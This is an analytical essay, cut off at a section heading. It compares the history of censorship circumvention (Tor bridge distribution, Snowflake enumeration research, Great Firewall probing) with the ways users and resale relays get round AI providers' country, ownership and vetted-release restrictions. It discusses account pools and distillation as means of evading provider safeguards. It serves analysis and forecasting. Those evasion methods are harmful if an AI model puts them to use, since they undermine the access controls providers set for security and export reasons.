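# What the history of censorship circumvention predicts about access to restricted AI models

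## How a state blocks a website and how an AI provider blocks a user

Internet censorship is the deliberate blocking or impairing of access to online resources, and censorship circumvention is reaching those resources anyway. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) traces discussion of national internet censorship back to the mid-1990s. Restrictions on access to AI models are much newer. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, refuse to serve certain countries, businesses and uses, and a market of intermediaries now sells the access they refuse to provide.

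When a state blocks a website or an AI provider blocks a user, someone wants to reach a service, a more powerful party tries to stop them, and an intermediary offers a way around the block. To the extent that the two cases are alike, the history of censorship and evasion should help forecast how restricted AI access will spread and how companies will detect it. An important difference is that the operator of a censored website wants blocked visitors to get through, while an AI company does not want the users it has blocked.

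### Where the block sits

In this comparison, a censor is a state that blocks its own residents from content by controlling the network between them and that content. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) describes where a state can do this, including the international gateways that carry traffic in and out of a country and the internet service providers (ISPs) that connect its households. ISPs suit a censor well because they are easy to list, usually fall under its jurisdiction, and can identify the traffic of all their users. From these points, the censor can drop a connection, slow it down or answer it with a false error.

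Every packet of data carries the addresses of its sender and its destination, which the censor can read. On an unencrypted connection, the censor can also read the name of the page and the text on it. Encryption now hides both for most web traffic, but the name of the site is often still sent unencrypted when the connection opens, and packet sizes can reveal what kind of software is in use. A user who also wants to hide the destination can send the traffic through a proxy, a server that forwards it, so that the censor sees only a connection to the proxy. The censor then has to work out from addresses and traffic patterns whether that connection is what it appears to be.

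An AI provider, the company that runs a model and decides who may use it, can block users at its own servers, so it needs no equipment along the route. Users reach the model through an account, which ties their requests to contact and payment details and which the provider can suspend. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, an analysis of the resale market by Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports that Anthropic asks for a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address at sign-up. The provider also sees the network address each request comes from and necessarily receives the text of the request. It can compare accounts as well. Anthropic's Clio system, which looks for patterns across accounts and conversations, once found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to produce search-engine spam.

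The censor can find out which subscriber is sending traffic, but often not where it ends up or what it contains. The provider can read every word of a request but may not know who wrote it, because a request sent through an intermediary can arrive with the intermediary's address and account.

Blocking by the destination server is older than commercial AI. In May 2018, *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (Afroz, Tschantz and colleagues, 2018) tested 7,081 web addresses from 16 locations, looking for sites that always loaded in the United States but never in Pakistan, or never in Africa. It then traced each failed connection to see whether the site's own server had refused it or something along the way had interfered. It attributed the failure to the server with high confidence for 14 of the 42 sites that never loaded in Pakistan and 13 of the 19 that never loaded in Africa. These are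 deliberate underestimates, because the study preferred missing a case to wrongly blaming a server. Discussions on social media and web forums suggested two motives, fear of fraud or hacking and the expense of serving distant regions.

Afroz and colleagues also draw a distinction central to this comparison, between a company refusing visitors itself and censorship, which typically means a third party interfering between willing participants. Even when a company does the blocking, a government may have required it. *ICLab* (2019), a study of censorship measurements from around the world, gives the example of Google restricting visitors from Iran to enforce US sanctions.

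To get around state censorship, a proxy only needs to get traffic past the censor, because the website's operator doesn't object to the visit. When an AI provider does the blocking, the request also needs an account in good standing, which somebody has to obtain, pay for and replace when the provider closes it. Censors also generally allow anything that isn't on their lists of forbidden sites, keywords and protocols, whereas OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and treats everywhere else as unsupported.

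### VPNs, APIs, relays and distillation

A virtual private network (VPN) hides a user's ultimate destination from censors, according to *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026). It encrypts the traffic and sends it to a server elsewhere, which forwards it to the website. The website sees that server's address, so a person in Shanghai can appear to be in Singapore. This side effect matters for AI because geoblocking, the refusal of service based on a user's apparent location, depends on the address.

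An application programming interface, or API, lets a program, rather than a person at a browser, send requests to a model and receive answers. Developers use it to build AI into their products. Because the exchange is between two programs, a third can relay messages between them without the customer noticing much difference.

A relay is a business that forwards customers' requests to an AI model through accounts it controls. Chinese developers call it a "transfer station". The customer pays in local currency and needs neither a VPN nor a foreign credit card. A sizable relay spreads its customers over many accounts, called an account pool, and has to keep restocking the pool. The relay can also read and store everything that passes through it. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reported that China's security ministry had cautioned developers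 about relays for roughly this reason, citing privacy breaches and illicit trading in data.

Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger one, using a large number of the stronger model's answers. Any single request may look like ordinary use, but the volume and purpose differ. A relay's logs would suit distillation well, especially logs of long programming sessions, though Qian treats the claim that relay operators systematically sell them as unverified.

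### What providers restrict, and why

The most familiar restriction is by country. In *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, OpenAI warns that customers who use or offer its services in an unsupported country may lose their accounts, and says it blocks people who pay with methods from such countries. Anthropic also restricts by corporate ownership, so a rule that covers a parent company covers its subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives the reasons: authoritarian governments can compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and those companies could use Claude for military purposes or to improve rival models through distillation. OpenAI cut off API access from China in July 2024 without giving a specific reason and without being forced to by Washington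 or Beijing, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

Other restrictions don't depend on where the user is. Under a vetted release, the provider offers a model only to organisations it has approved. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, giving access to a small number of partners for defensive work. The public got Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model but restricted by use. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check incoming requests and block those that appear to ask for help with a cyberattack.

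A provider needs to know a customer's location to enforce a country rule, who controls the company to enforce an ownership rule, and the customer's identity to enforce a vetted release. A relay can hide all three, because the provider sees only the relay's account. But the provider still receives the text of each request and can run a classifier on it, whichever account sent it. Resale should therefore weaken restrictions by use less than restrictions by country, at least when the harm is visible in a single request. Restrictions by use are weaker when the harm shows only across many requests, because someone can spread those requests over many accounts.

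An AI provider that can inspect every request may still be unable to establish who is sending it, as Anthropic found within days of launching Fable 5. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody. The government lifted the controls on June 30, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Fortune, 2026).

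### Blocked from both sides

A person in mainland China may face two blocks at once, one from the Great Firewall, the state's national filtering system, and one from the AI provider. OpenAI left mainland China and Hong Kong off its list of supported places from the day it released ChatGPT, according to ChinaTalk's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*. Developers said that for a time they could still call the API from Chinese addresses without a VPN, though the calls sometimes failed. OpenAI moved to block this access in July 2024. On the first full day of the new block, seven developers around the country said they were still using the company's models through VPNs and third-party services.

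Qian thinks the Chinese government is not especially motivated at present to keep developers away from advanced American models, while Anthropic is serious about keeping them out. If she is right, the provider is the main obstacle for a Chinese developer, and experience with getting past the Great Firewall helps only with the easier of the two blocks.

### Four predictions

The history of censorship suggests four things about restricted AI access, and each of them could turn out to be wrong.

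Qian concludes from past censorship that blocking makes access harder or more expensive without ending it. Determined users get through, and the difficulty creates a market for people who can reduce it. The seven developers of July 2024 fit this pattern, but they are only the people a reporter managed to find. A large and lasting fall in use would count against Qian's prediction, and China may have had one. ChinaFile's *IV. Evading the Locknet* cites estimates that about 30 percent of the country's internet users had circumvention tools in 2015 and 2018, but only about 3 percent in 2022, after a crackdown on VPNs that began in 2017. The estimates rest on small samples, and some have no stated method. If they are even roughly right, though, blocking can stop nearly everyone except determined users. The claim that blocking makes access harder or more expensive is also open to question, because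 Chinese relays advertise Claude at around a tenth of the official price. Unless their customers get worse answers, have their data exposed or lose the service, blocking has not made access harder or more expensive for them.

Intermediaries should multiply as controls tighten, because each new check, whether of a phone number, a bank card, or an identity document and live photograph, requires something that many users cannot supply and a specialist can. This is hard to test by counting relay servers. The headline of *80,000 relay servers help users in China...* (Markovic, 2026) does not match the summary beneath it, which gives a figure of over 10,800, and a server is not the same as a business. Services also disappear and are replaced, so a stream of new names might hide a constant number of sellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services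 that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and four of the 17 had shut by the time of writing. The prediction fails if independent sellers become fewer after a provider tightens its rules, or if a few large ones absorb the trade. It would also be much less useful if relays grew just as fast in countries that providers serve, because high official prices drive people to relays too.

Collateral damage is the legitimate use that a block stops along with its target. The prediction is that it limits detection, because a censor or provider that could catch more evaders holds back to avoid hitting too many innocent users. Wendzel and colleagues describe a standard model in which the censor classifies traffic and weighs the damage a block would do before deciding. Not every censor gives that damage much weight. In February 2012 Iran interfered with encrypted web connections in general, although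 the vast majority had nothing to do with circumvention. *Network Traffic Obfuscation and Automated Internet Censorship* (2016) treats this as an example of a censor insensitive to such harm. AI providers accept some collateral damage too. OpenAI acknowledges that customers who have travelled to an unsupported country may keep getting errors after they come home, and Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to stop many requests that were probably harmless. The June suspension shut out every user, but it resulted from a government order, so it is poor evidence of what a provider would choose. Better evidence against the prediction would be a provider that keeps banning widely despite losing many honest customers, or one that uses account and payment data to identify relays with almost no harm to other users. A provider may also leave relays alone simply because looking for them is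 expensive, rather than to spare innocent users.

Large relays should be easier to find than small ones. A relay with thousands of customers has to advertise to strangers, who may include investigators, and its accounts leave more traffic to compare. Qian observes that relays become less safe to run as they grow, though she is referring to Chinese regulation, not detection by Anthropic. But size may also help a relay hide, because a large enough pool of accounts lets each one look like a modest customer. The prediction is wrong if large relays outlast small ones, or if providers close small ones just as readily. A provider that finds a relay may also fail to stop it. The most popular service in Zhang and colleagues' sample was widely known, since papers that used it had gathered more than 5,900 citations by December 2025. The public record is also skewed toward large relays. Anthropic reported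 in February 2026 that it had found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, but providers may not announce the small relays they close routinely, and nobody can count the relays they miss.

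## How Tor hands out proxy addresses without giving them to censors

Tor is a free network that hides who is talking to whom by passing each user's traffic through several volunteers' servers. Anyone can download the list of these servers, so a censor can block them all. To help people get around such blocks, the Tor Project, which maintains the software, keeps some additional entry servers, called bridges, off the list. It gives each bridge's address to only a few users at a time.

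Somebody still has to tell users the proxy addresses, and any channel that reaches users also reaches a censor posing as one. This is the proxy distribution problem. The censor's agents live in the same country as the people they imitate, use the same software and send the same requests. *Enemy At the Gateways* (Nasr, Farhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how an agent asks for a proxy as a censored user would, then passes the address to the censorship authority, which pools its agents' reports and decides what to block. Repeating this until the authority knows most of the hidden proxies is called enumeration. *Obscura* (Vilalonga, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the cost-effective techniques that censors still tend to favour.

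The obvious defence is to tell each person very little. But that works only if the operator can tell people apart, and a state can open thousands of email accounts and connect from thousands of network addresses. These are Sybil identities, meaning many identities controlled by one actor who pretends to be many people. (With AI models the roles are reversed, and the provider is the party facing them.)

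### Tor's channels, and how China got through them

Nasr and colleagues describe three ways to get a bridge. The Tor software could fetch addresses directly, a web page gave them to visitors who solved a CAPTCHA, and an automatic email service answered requests from Gmail, Yahoo and Riseup accounts. Tor distinguished users by their network address or email account and gave each user at most three bridge addresses in a given period.

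According to *Ten ways to discover Tor bridges* (Dingledine, 2011), Tor's system placed its bridges on a ring, mapped each user's network address or account name to a point on the same ring, and returned the next few bridges after that point. Someone who asked twice would get mostly the same bridges, so a censor who wanted more needed a different address or account. Tor also divided its bridges among distribution channels, so that losing one channel didn't expose the bridges in the others. In October 2011 it was giving out 176 bridges through the web page and 201 through Gmail, and had 165 left for other routes such as personal contacts.

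According to Dingledine, China broke the web channel in September 2009 just by pretending to be enough users from enough different parts of the internet. It broke the Gmail channel in March 2010.

China probably emptied Tor's public channels quickly without ever learning every bridge, though later papers often simplify this history. Nasr and colleagues, for example, write that Chinese censors enumerated all Tor bridges within a single month. Messages from the time support a narrower claim. In March 2010 Andrew Lewman of the Tor Project, in *Drop Tor users via bridges by over 2/3*, agreed with a correspondent who presumed that China had collected the addresses over a "somewhat extended period". Two months later, in *Bridges and China* (2010), he wrote that China seemed to have crawled the whole web pool and perhaps the email pool, while three other pools remained, one of them in reserve. The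 circumvention company Lantern, summarising a 2013 research paper, also limits the one-month figure to bridges that Tor gave out by network address or Gmail account. The partial loss still did great damage. Lewman estimated that daily connections from China had fallen from around 100,000 to about 5,000, though China had also blocked Tor's public servers.

Groups other than states can also collect bridge addresses in bulk. According to Lantern's summary of a 2012 study led by Zhen Ling, researchers used about 500 machines and 2,000 Yahoo accounts to find 2,365 bridges in about a month.

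### How many identities a censor needs

Suppose there are 1,000 bridges and each identity receives three of them at random. One identity has a 0.3 percent chance of receiving any particular bridge and a 99.7 percent chance of missing it. If the censor has k identities, the share of bridges it can expect to see is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^k

This comes to about 50 percent at k = 230 and 95 percent at k = 1,000. The last few bridges take the most identities to find, because by the thousandth identity the censor already has most of the addresses it receives. Each further request then yields an average of 0.15 new addresses. Reaching 99 percent takes about 1,530 identities.

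Because each ordinary user has three bridges, the share of users who lose access is smaller than the share of bridges the censor blocks. If the censor blocks half the bridges at random, a user loses all three with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. If it blocks 95 percent, about 86 percent of users lose all three.

If each identity receives three addresses, a censor needs roughly as many identities as there are bridges to learn 95 percent of the addresses. Tor's web pool had 176 bridges in 2011, so about 175 well-scattered identities would have been enough. Ten times the bridges would require ten times the identities, which is still not many for a government. If the operator gave out one address at a time instead of three, the censor would need about 3,000 identities to learn 95 percent of 1,000 addresses. But a user with only one address loses access when that bridge is blocked, so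 blocking half the bridges would cut off half the users.

The calculation also assumes a fixed set of bridges. In practice, bridges disappear and new ones replace them, at a rate called turnover. In *Strategies for getting more bridge addresses* (2011), Dingledine says he had been wrong to frame the contest as having more bridges than the censor could learn. He now thought it depended on whether new addresses arrived faster than the censor could block them. Tor was in a poor position by that measure, with Gmail users sending 8,000 requests a day for bridges from a pool of fewer than a thousand.

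### Puzzles and trust

Dingledine wanted a method that made attackers do more work than legitimate users. In 2003, Nick Feamster and others proposed making every user solve a computational puzzle for each proxy. As Nasr and colleagues recount, Feamster's group also showed that an adversary could discover 95 percent of 100,000 proxies by solving 300,000 puzzles. The formula above gives the same figure if each puzzle yields one random proxy. Puzzles slow a censor down only if its computing power is not vastly greater than an ordinary user's, and a puzzle hard enough to slow a state down would take unbearably long on an old phone. CAPTCHAs have a similar weakness, because a censor can pay people to solve them.

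Another approach relies on who knows whom. In Proximax, a 2011 design, trusted users invite others, and the system arranges users in a tree based on these invitations. A branch gains trust while its proxies stay up and loses trust when censors block them, and new proxies go to the more trusted branches (Fares, Fulsundar and Hopper, 2026, *The Game Has Changed*). Thousands of new email accounts are therefore useless to a censor unless an existing user vouches for them.

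*rBridge* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2013) is designed to stop corrupt users from blocking bridges repeatedly. Users earn credits for as long as their bridges stay up, and they spend credits to replace a blocked bridge or invite a friend. A censor's agent who blocks every bridge they receive soon runs out of credits. The scheme also uses cryptography to keep the distributor from learning which bridges a user has, since that record would be dangerous if it leaked. Salmon and Lox are similar schemes. As Fares and colleagues describe this approach, users gain credit when their proxies last, come under suspicion when they don't, and can invite others once their record is good enough. The schemes differ in how they score users and in how much the operator can see of who knows whom.

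All these designs depend on inferring who gave a bridge away. When a censor blocks a bridge, everyone who knew its address is equally suspect. If 40 people share the bridge, the capacity rBridge's designers used, a single agent of the censor damages the standing of 39 honest users. The censor can also delay blocking while its agents earn trust and invite more agents. Nasr and colleagues object that Proximax and rBridge were tested only against weaker adversaries, and that the agents in rBridge's tests acted independently of one another.

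Even when it works, distributing bridges through trusted contacts excludes people who urgently need one but have no such contact. Dingledine also worried that groups of friends would end up sharing the same bridges, so a censor watching the traffic could work out who knows whom. Still, in 2011 he thought that informal distribution through personal contacts was working better than any of Tor's other methods.

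### How many bridges a guarantee costs

Some researchers have asked how many bridges an operator would need to be sure that every honest user gets a working one. Mohammad Mahdian gave bounds in 2010 for the case where the operator knows how many users are corrupt. Zamani, Saia and Crandall (2016), in *TorBricks*, report that when this number, t, is large, Mahdian's method needs at most

t × (1 + ⌈log₂(n/t)⌉)

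bridges for n users, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 10,000 users, 100 of them agents, this comes to 800 bridges. When t is small, a different method needs a number of bridges that grows roughly with the square of t. No real operator knows t, however, and Nasr and colleagues point out that Mahdian also puts no limit on how many people a proxy can serve.

TorBricks removes the need to know t by responding to what the censor does. The distributor starts with a small set of bridges and assigns them to users at random. If the number blocked passes a threshold, it moves to a new round with twice as many bridges, all currently unblocked, and reassigns everyone. A censor that blocks little therefore costs the operator little. The procedure runs in several parallel copies, so that a user who is unlucky in one will probably be fine in another. Zamani and colleagues prove that with high probability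 every honest user can connect after

⌈log₂⌈(t + 1)/32⌉⌉ + 1

rounds. For 1,000 corrupt users that means six rounds, however many honest users there are.

Tor may not have enough bridges for this method. The number needed grows in proportion to t × log n, where t is the number of corrupt users and n is the total number of users, and the proof assumes the distributor can always get more bridges. With 1,000 corrupt users among a million, t × log₂ n is about 20,000, ignoring the constant factor, while Tor had about 3,000 bridges in March 2016. The method would also send each of those million users about 60 addresses instead of three. The distributor also has to know when a censor has blocked a bridge. Zamani and colleagues assume it can find out by running tests from outside the censored country.

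### A game between the distributor and the censor

Nasr and colleagues treat proxy distribution as a contest in which both the distributor and the censor plan. They borrow a procedure for matching students with colleges. Students apply to their first choice, and each college provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This continues until every student has a place or has run out of colleges. The result is stable, meaning that no student and college would both prefer each other to what they ended up with. In the model, users correspond to students and proxies to colleges. The distributor works out the preferences of both, because users don't know which proxies exist.

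A user's score with a proxy is

α₁ · min(T, T_max) − α₂ · R − α₃ · γ − α₄ · δ − α₅ · d

Here T is the time the user has spent using proxies, capped so that an agent can't earn unlimited credit by leaving one connection open. R counts requests for new addresses, γ captures requests from people who weren't using the proxies they had, δ counts the blocked proxies the user has known, and d is the user's distance from the proxy. The α's are weights the operator chooses. The formula includes distance partly because it tends to put neighbours on the same proxies, so many agents in one place keep learning the same few addresses.

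An agent could raise its score by behaving like a real user. Nasr, Farhang and colleagues note in their 2017 draft that this would have a downside for the censor and that no real censor was known to do it. Before blocking a proxy, the censor in their model does weigh the users it would cut off against the standing its agents would lose, so it sometimes leaves a known proxy alone for a while.

In the simulations, this calculating censor did more damage than one that blocked proxies as soon as it found them. Against the latter, the matching procedure kept more people connected than rBridge did. With ten new users a day, one in twenty of them a censor's agent, and proxies that could each serve 40 people, the system needed about three new proxies a day to hold steady. With no new proxies, the share of connected users kept falling even against the least strategic censor. Nasr and colleagues conclude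 that no distribution method can protect a set of proxies unless new ones are added.

The paper also reports that infiltration in the first year was very hard to undo, because by then many honest users had used bridges that were later blocked, which made them look like agents. A simulated system did much better when agents made up only 2 percent of users in the first year, as an invitation scheme might ensure, and 10 percent later. The paper is less clear about how much early infiltration is too much, since it also says that a system with 20 percent agents can survive if enough new proxies arrive.

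The model takes the proportion of agents as given, so it can help an operator cope with Sybil identities but not keep them out. It also covers only censors' attempts to find proxies by asking for them. Censors have other methods, including active probing, which means connecting to a suspected proxy to test whether it is one.

Fares and colleagues added two attacks based on watching traffic. In a zig-zag attack, which Dingledine had described in 2011, the censor sees who connects to a known bridge, looks at what else those people connect to, and repeats. In host profiling, the censor counts suspicious connections to each server and blocks servers that pass a threshold. Both attacks defeated the supposedly optimal matching. Host profiling cut off essentially all users within 30 steps of the simulation while blocking no more than 30 percent of innocent servers. The zig-zag attack eventually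 blocked about half of the innocent servers.

Much simpler systems with a constant flow of short-lived proxies did far better. Fares and colleagues compared supplies of 200 and 250 new proxies per step, with 200 new users arriving at each step. More users went without a connection with 200 new proxies per step and no censor than with 250 and a censor blocking proxies.

### Snowflake gives up on secret addresses

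They had in mind Snowflake, a system the Tor Project runs. In 2011 Dingledine had described a web page whose visitors would lend their network addresses as proxies for as long as they kept the page open. Snowflake works similarly. Volunteers install a browser extension or a phone app, or run a program on a server, and their devices act as proxies while online.

A user's software first contacts a central server called the broker, through a channel that is hard to block without also blocking major web services. The broker picks a volunteer who recently reported being available and passes connection details between the two. The user's software then connects directly to the volunteer's device, using the technology that browsers use for video calls, and the device passes the traffic to a Tor bridge. The first channel would be too expensive for everybody's browsing, but it only has to carry the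 messages that set up the connection.

Snowflake lets users ask for a proxy as often as they like. It relies on having a great many proxies that don't stay around long enough to be worth blocking. About half leave within a day, according to an earlier study by Snowflake's developers. It also relies on collateral damage. Most volunteers run their proxies on ordinary home internet connections, so a censor that blocks whole networks to stop the proxies will block other things too.

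Chen, Bocovich and colleagues tested both protections in *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026), published at CCS, a leading computer security conference. Bocovich works for the Tor Project. For 48 days, from May 8 to June 24, 2025, two modified Snowflake clients repeatedly asked the real broker for proxies. The study needed two clients because Snowflake divides its volunteers into two pools. The larger pool is mostly browsers and phones on home connections. The other is much smaller, consists mostly of dedicated servers, and can also serve users behind restrictive network equipment.

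The researchers designed the attack to do little harm. Their clients never connected to the proxies they received, and the researchers scrambled the addresses they stored, using a key that they later threw away. They had planned to continue for six to twelve months but stopped when Iran shut down much of its internet and people there needed the proxies.

The two clients collected 21,443 addresses in almost 1,000 networks (autonomous systems, each a block of the internet run by a single operator, such as an internet provider). Of these, 13,152 came from the large pool and 8,291 from the small one. These numbers are less worrying for the large pool, which had about 150,000 addresses on an average day, than for the small pool, which had only about 2,500. The clients therefore saw a much larger share of the small pool.

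Discovery slowed over time. Every thousand answers from the broker contained 67 new addresses in the first week and 18 in the last. Half of the final total had turned up by May 26. Chen and colleagues attribute the slowdown to turnover, but repetition also contributed a lot. The most frequently returned 1 percent of proxies made up 36 percent of the answers in the large pool and 28 percent in the small one, and the broker returned one proxy 15,830 times. The broker favours proxies that report a light load, and a big server polls it every few seconds, even after being assigned a user. A volunteer's browser polls once a minute and usually drops out of the pool while it serves somebody. The servers that carry the most users are therefore the ones an attacker finds first.

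The crisis in Iran made this worse. Between June 12 and June 15, the number of proxies visible to the two clients fell by 38 percent as new users took up the small volunteer-run proxies. In home and mobile networks, the daily count dropped from an average of 1,033 before the surge to 552 during it. In hosting companies' networks, it fell only from 1,006 to 951, so the most valuable targets remained exposed.

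### What blocking would do

The blocking figures are estimates, because the researchers didn't block any proxies. They assumed that each day a censor blocked every address it had seen on earlier days, and that real users got the same mix of proxies as the test clients. If a fraction p of the broker's answers still leads to an unblocked proxy, a user can expect (1 − p)/p failed attempts before one works. By June 24 this came to 26.5 failures in the large pool and 24.6 in the small one, which means that only about one answer in 27 still led to an unblocked proxy.

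That is a nuisance, but Snowflake's software retries automatically. The censor would also have to keep probing, because a list of addresses goes out of date. A list frozen on one day covered 79 percent of the proxies seen the next day, but only about 65 percent after a longer delay, which the paper gives as two weeks in one place and one week in another.

Blocking whole networks saves the censor this work, because it catches volunteers who haven't yet appeared. Chen and colleagues ranked networks by how often their proxies turned up. Blocking the top 1 percent, only eight or nine networks, removed 30.1 percent of the observed proxies in the large pool and 30.9 percent in the small one. It affected none of the 100 most popular websites and 2.45 percent of the top million. Blocking the top 5 percent of networks removed more than half the proxies and still affected none of the top 100 sites.

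Internet providers' networks, which connect many people but host few websites, contained 83 percent of the proxies. Germany alone accounted for 47 percent of the addresses, and three German providers for two-thirds of those. The study counts addresses, not machines, so a volunteer whose provider often assigns a new address counts many times. Hosting companies had only 13 percent of the proxies, and blocking their networks would block far more popular websites. Adding Amazon's main network to the list of blocked networks raised the share of top-100 sites affected from 1.4 to 5.5 percent, and adding Cloudflare's raised it from 8.2 to 17.8 percent.

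The paper also estimates that if the censor blocked every network in which it had ever seen a proxy, users could expect 1,349 failed attempts in the large pool and 3,014 in the small one by June 24. This block would be much broader than the one with low collateral damage, and would include Amazon and other large hosts. By the same formula, a block that spoiled 30 percent of answers would cause the average user less than half a failed attempt, and one that spoiled half would cause one. The low collateral damage and the thousands of retries therefore come from different strategies. A censor might get much of the effect with less collateral damage by blocking whole home networks and blocking the large servers one at a time, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

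Chen and colleagues also measure collateral damage narrowly, by counting only websites. A country that cuts off a large German internet provider also cuts its residents off from games, file sharing and other direct connections with that provider's customers. They acknowledge this and leave it to later work. How much a censor would care about the damage is a political question, and Iran and Russia have both accepted wide disruption in periods of unrest.

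### Stronger attackers in simulation

Running a stronger attack on the live system would have been irresponsible because people depend on it, so the researchers built a simulator around the broker's own code. The simulator had about 61,600 users and an average of about 125,000 proxies, 2.7 percent of which left every hour. Each run simulated 30 days.

An attacker with 32 malicious clients, each requesting a proxy once a second, saw 95 percent of all the proxies that had appeared. With two clients, the attacker saw 71 percent. Faster proxy turnover slightly increased the share found in the larger attack, because the broker puts new, unused proxies at the front of the queue, where the attacker soon finds them.

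Turnover made a great difference to blocking, though. In these runs, the censor blocked every proxy as soon as it saw it.

| Proxies leaving per hour | Requests that failed at first | Median retries after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.675% | 99.8% | 14 |
| 2.7% (default) | 86.2% | 3 |
| 5.4% | 57.2% | 2 |
| 10.8% | 31.4% | 1 |

At the default rate, most users whose requests failed got through after a few tries. But one failed request in a hundred needed more than 100 tries, which takes over five minutes at three seconds per try.

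These percentages depend on how long a connection lasts, and no public data show this. Chen and colleagues assumed three hours. When they assumed 30 minutes, 99.7 percent of requests failed at first and the median number of retries rose to 200, because users came back more often and competed for the proxies that still worked. They use the simulations to learn which factors matter, and say the absolute numbers depend on the model. Turnover shifted the results in the same direction under both assumptions.

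The simulator also exposed an attack using malicious proxies. The broker did not verify the load that proxies reported, so a proxy could move to the front of the queue by reporting that it was serving minus one users. Two such proxies, requesting work every second, received almost 20 percent of all user requests. An attacker running them could have collected Snowflake users' network addresses or refused to pass on their traffic.

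### What Snowflake changed

The developers already knew malicious proxies were possible but had given them low priority. In April 2026 they made the broker reject negative loads. The broker still has to trust other reports, because it can't see when a connection between a user and a volunteer ends.

A broader change limits how often proxies can poll the broker for work. In March 2026 the broker began telling each proxy when it could next poll, and in August the developers added code to reject proxies that poll too soon. If every proxy polls equally rarely, big servers no longer crowd out volunteers' browsers, and an attacker no longer keeps seeing the same valuable machines. In the simulations, longer intervals reduced both the share of failed requests and the longest waits. When the paper appeared, the developers had merged the code but were still deciding what intervals to use.

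They decided against limiting how often users can ask for a proxy, even though the number of malicious clients had the largest effect on enumeration. Honest users often need several attempts, many share one network address, and some channels to the broker hide the user's address, so a limit would be hard to apply fairly. Chen and colleagues suggest that small computational tasks or anonymous credentials might help in future, which returns to the 2003 problem of how to make requests harder for a state than for an ordinary person. They also suggest running more short-lived proxies at cloud companies, which would raise turnover and put more of the system in networks that are hard to block without disrupting other services.

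### Secrecy, turnover and concentration

Tor's bridges depend heavily on secrecy because they fail once the censor knows their addresses. Snowflake can survive a censor who has seen nearly every proxy, as long as most of those addresses soon go out of date. The number of hidden proxies is therefore a poor guide to how well they will last, and a few thousand that change every day may be safer than a much larger set that rarely changes.

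Turnover among proxies protects users much less when the new proxies resemble the old ones. A new volunteer who uses the same German internet provider as the last one can't help someone whose government has blocked that provider. When many proxies share a provider, a censor can block proxies it has never seen, and its willingness to do so depends on what else it would lose.

The account pools behind AI relays should have the same weakness. If many of a relay's accounts share a payment method or a way of signing up that few honest customers use, a provider could close them together, along with any replacements made the same way. Replacing accounts also costs a relay more than replacing addresses costs Snowflake, because the relay has to obtain every new account, while Snowflake's volunteers supply new addresses for free. But a relay has one advantage over Tor, which is that its customers never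 need to learn which account carried their request, whereas Tor can't help a user without revealing a bridge's address.

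## How China's Great Firewall detects proxies

The Great Firewall detects proxies by passively classifying traffic, which means judging a connection only by watching it, and by actively probing the servers it suspects. In 2009 and 2010, China found proxies by asking for bridge addresses, but that method reveals only the proxies that somebody is handing out. To find a server that one person rents abroad for private use, a censor has to look at the traffic crossing its border.

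Researchers mostly infer the firewall's rules from its behaviour. They send traffic between computers they control inside and outside China, then record which connections fail and which other computers connect to their servers.

### Probing Tor bridges

Tor wraps its traffic in TLS, the encryption that secure websites use, so a censor that blocked all TLS traffic would block those websites too. But Tor's software used to open each connection by offering the server an unusual list of encryption methods, and by 2012 the firewall was checking for that list. When it found a match, it connected to the server as a Tor user would, and blocked the server if it replied as a Tor bridge.

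Ensafi, Fifield and colleagues (2015), in *Examining How the Great Firewall Discovers Hidden Circumvention Servers*, measured how fast and how well the firewall found such servers. From December 2014 to February 2015 they ran six Tor clients in China, each connecting to its own bridge in Amazon's cloud. They never advertised the bridges, so the firewall should have been able to find them only by watching the connections. Nine other bridges, which no client in China contacted, showed how much random scanning any server receives.

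The team also made one server in France look like about 600 separate bridges and connected to each in turn from China. The median probe arrived 0.55 seconds after the connection that triggered it. In 2011, another researcher had seen the firewall send probes only every 15 minutes. About 12 hours after the first round, the firewall probed the same bridges again, presumably to see whether they were still running.

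Ensafi and colleagues counted 16,083 addresses in all that sent probes, nearly all of them in China. Blocking those addresses would not protect a bridge, because 95 percent of the addresses in the longest-running log appeared only once. When the researchers scanned the addresses, they got no answer at first, but hours later they often found what looked like ordinary home computers. Yet probes from unrelated addresses shared the same internal counters, which suggests that a few machines were producing them all. The researchers believed, but could not prove, that the firewall sent its probes through a large network of proxies.

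Plain Tor connections failed 88 percent of the time from China's academic network and 98 percent of the time from China Unicom, a commercial provider. Two disguised versions, obfs2 and obfs3, got through between 86 and 98 percent of the time. This surprised the researchers, because they had also recorded the firewall probing for both.

Tor's developers had first turned to these disguises because Iran was inspecting traffic to find and block Tor. Obfs2, introduced in 2012 as a quick workaround, encrypted Tor's traffic a second time so that it looked random, but it sent the key at the start of the connection, where a censor could read it. Obfs3 fixed that flaw, but its servers still answered anyone who contacted them, so a censor could pick out random-looking connections and probe the servers to check whether they were running Tor. In the next versions, including obfs4, a server responded only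 after the user's software proved that it knew a secret specific to that server, so a censor that had only the server's address learned nothing by probing it.

A censor's agent who poses as a user to get a bridge will presumably receive the secret too. This defence therefore works against a censor watching the network but doesn't solve Tor's problem of distributing bridges.

### Shadowsocks: a guess, then a check

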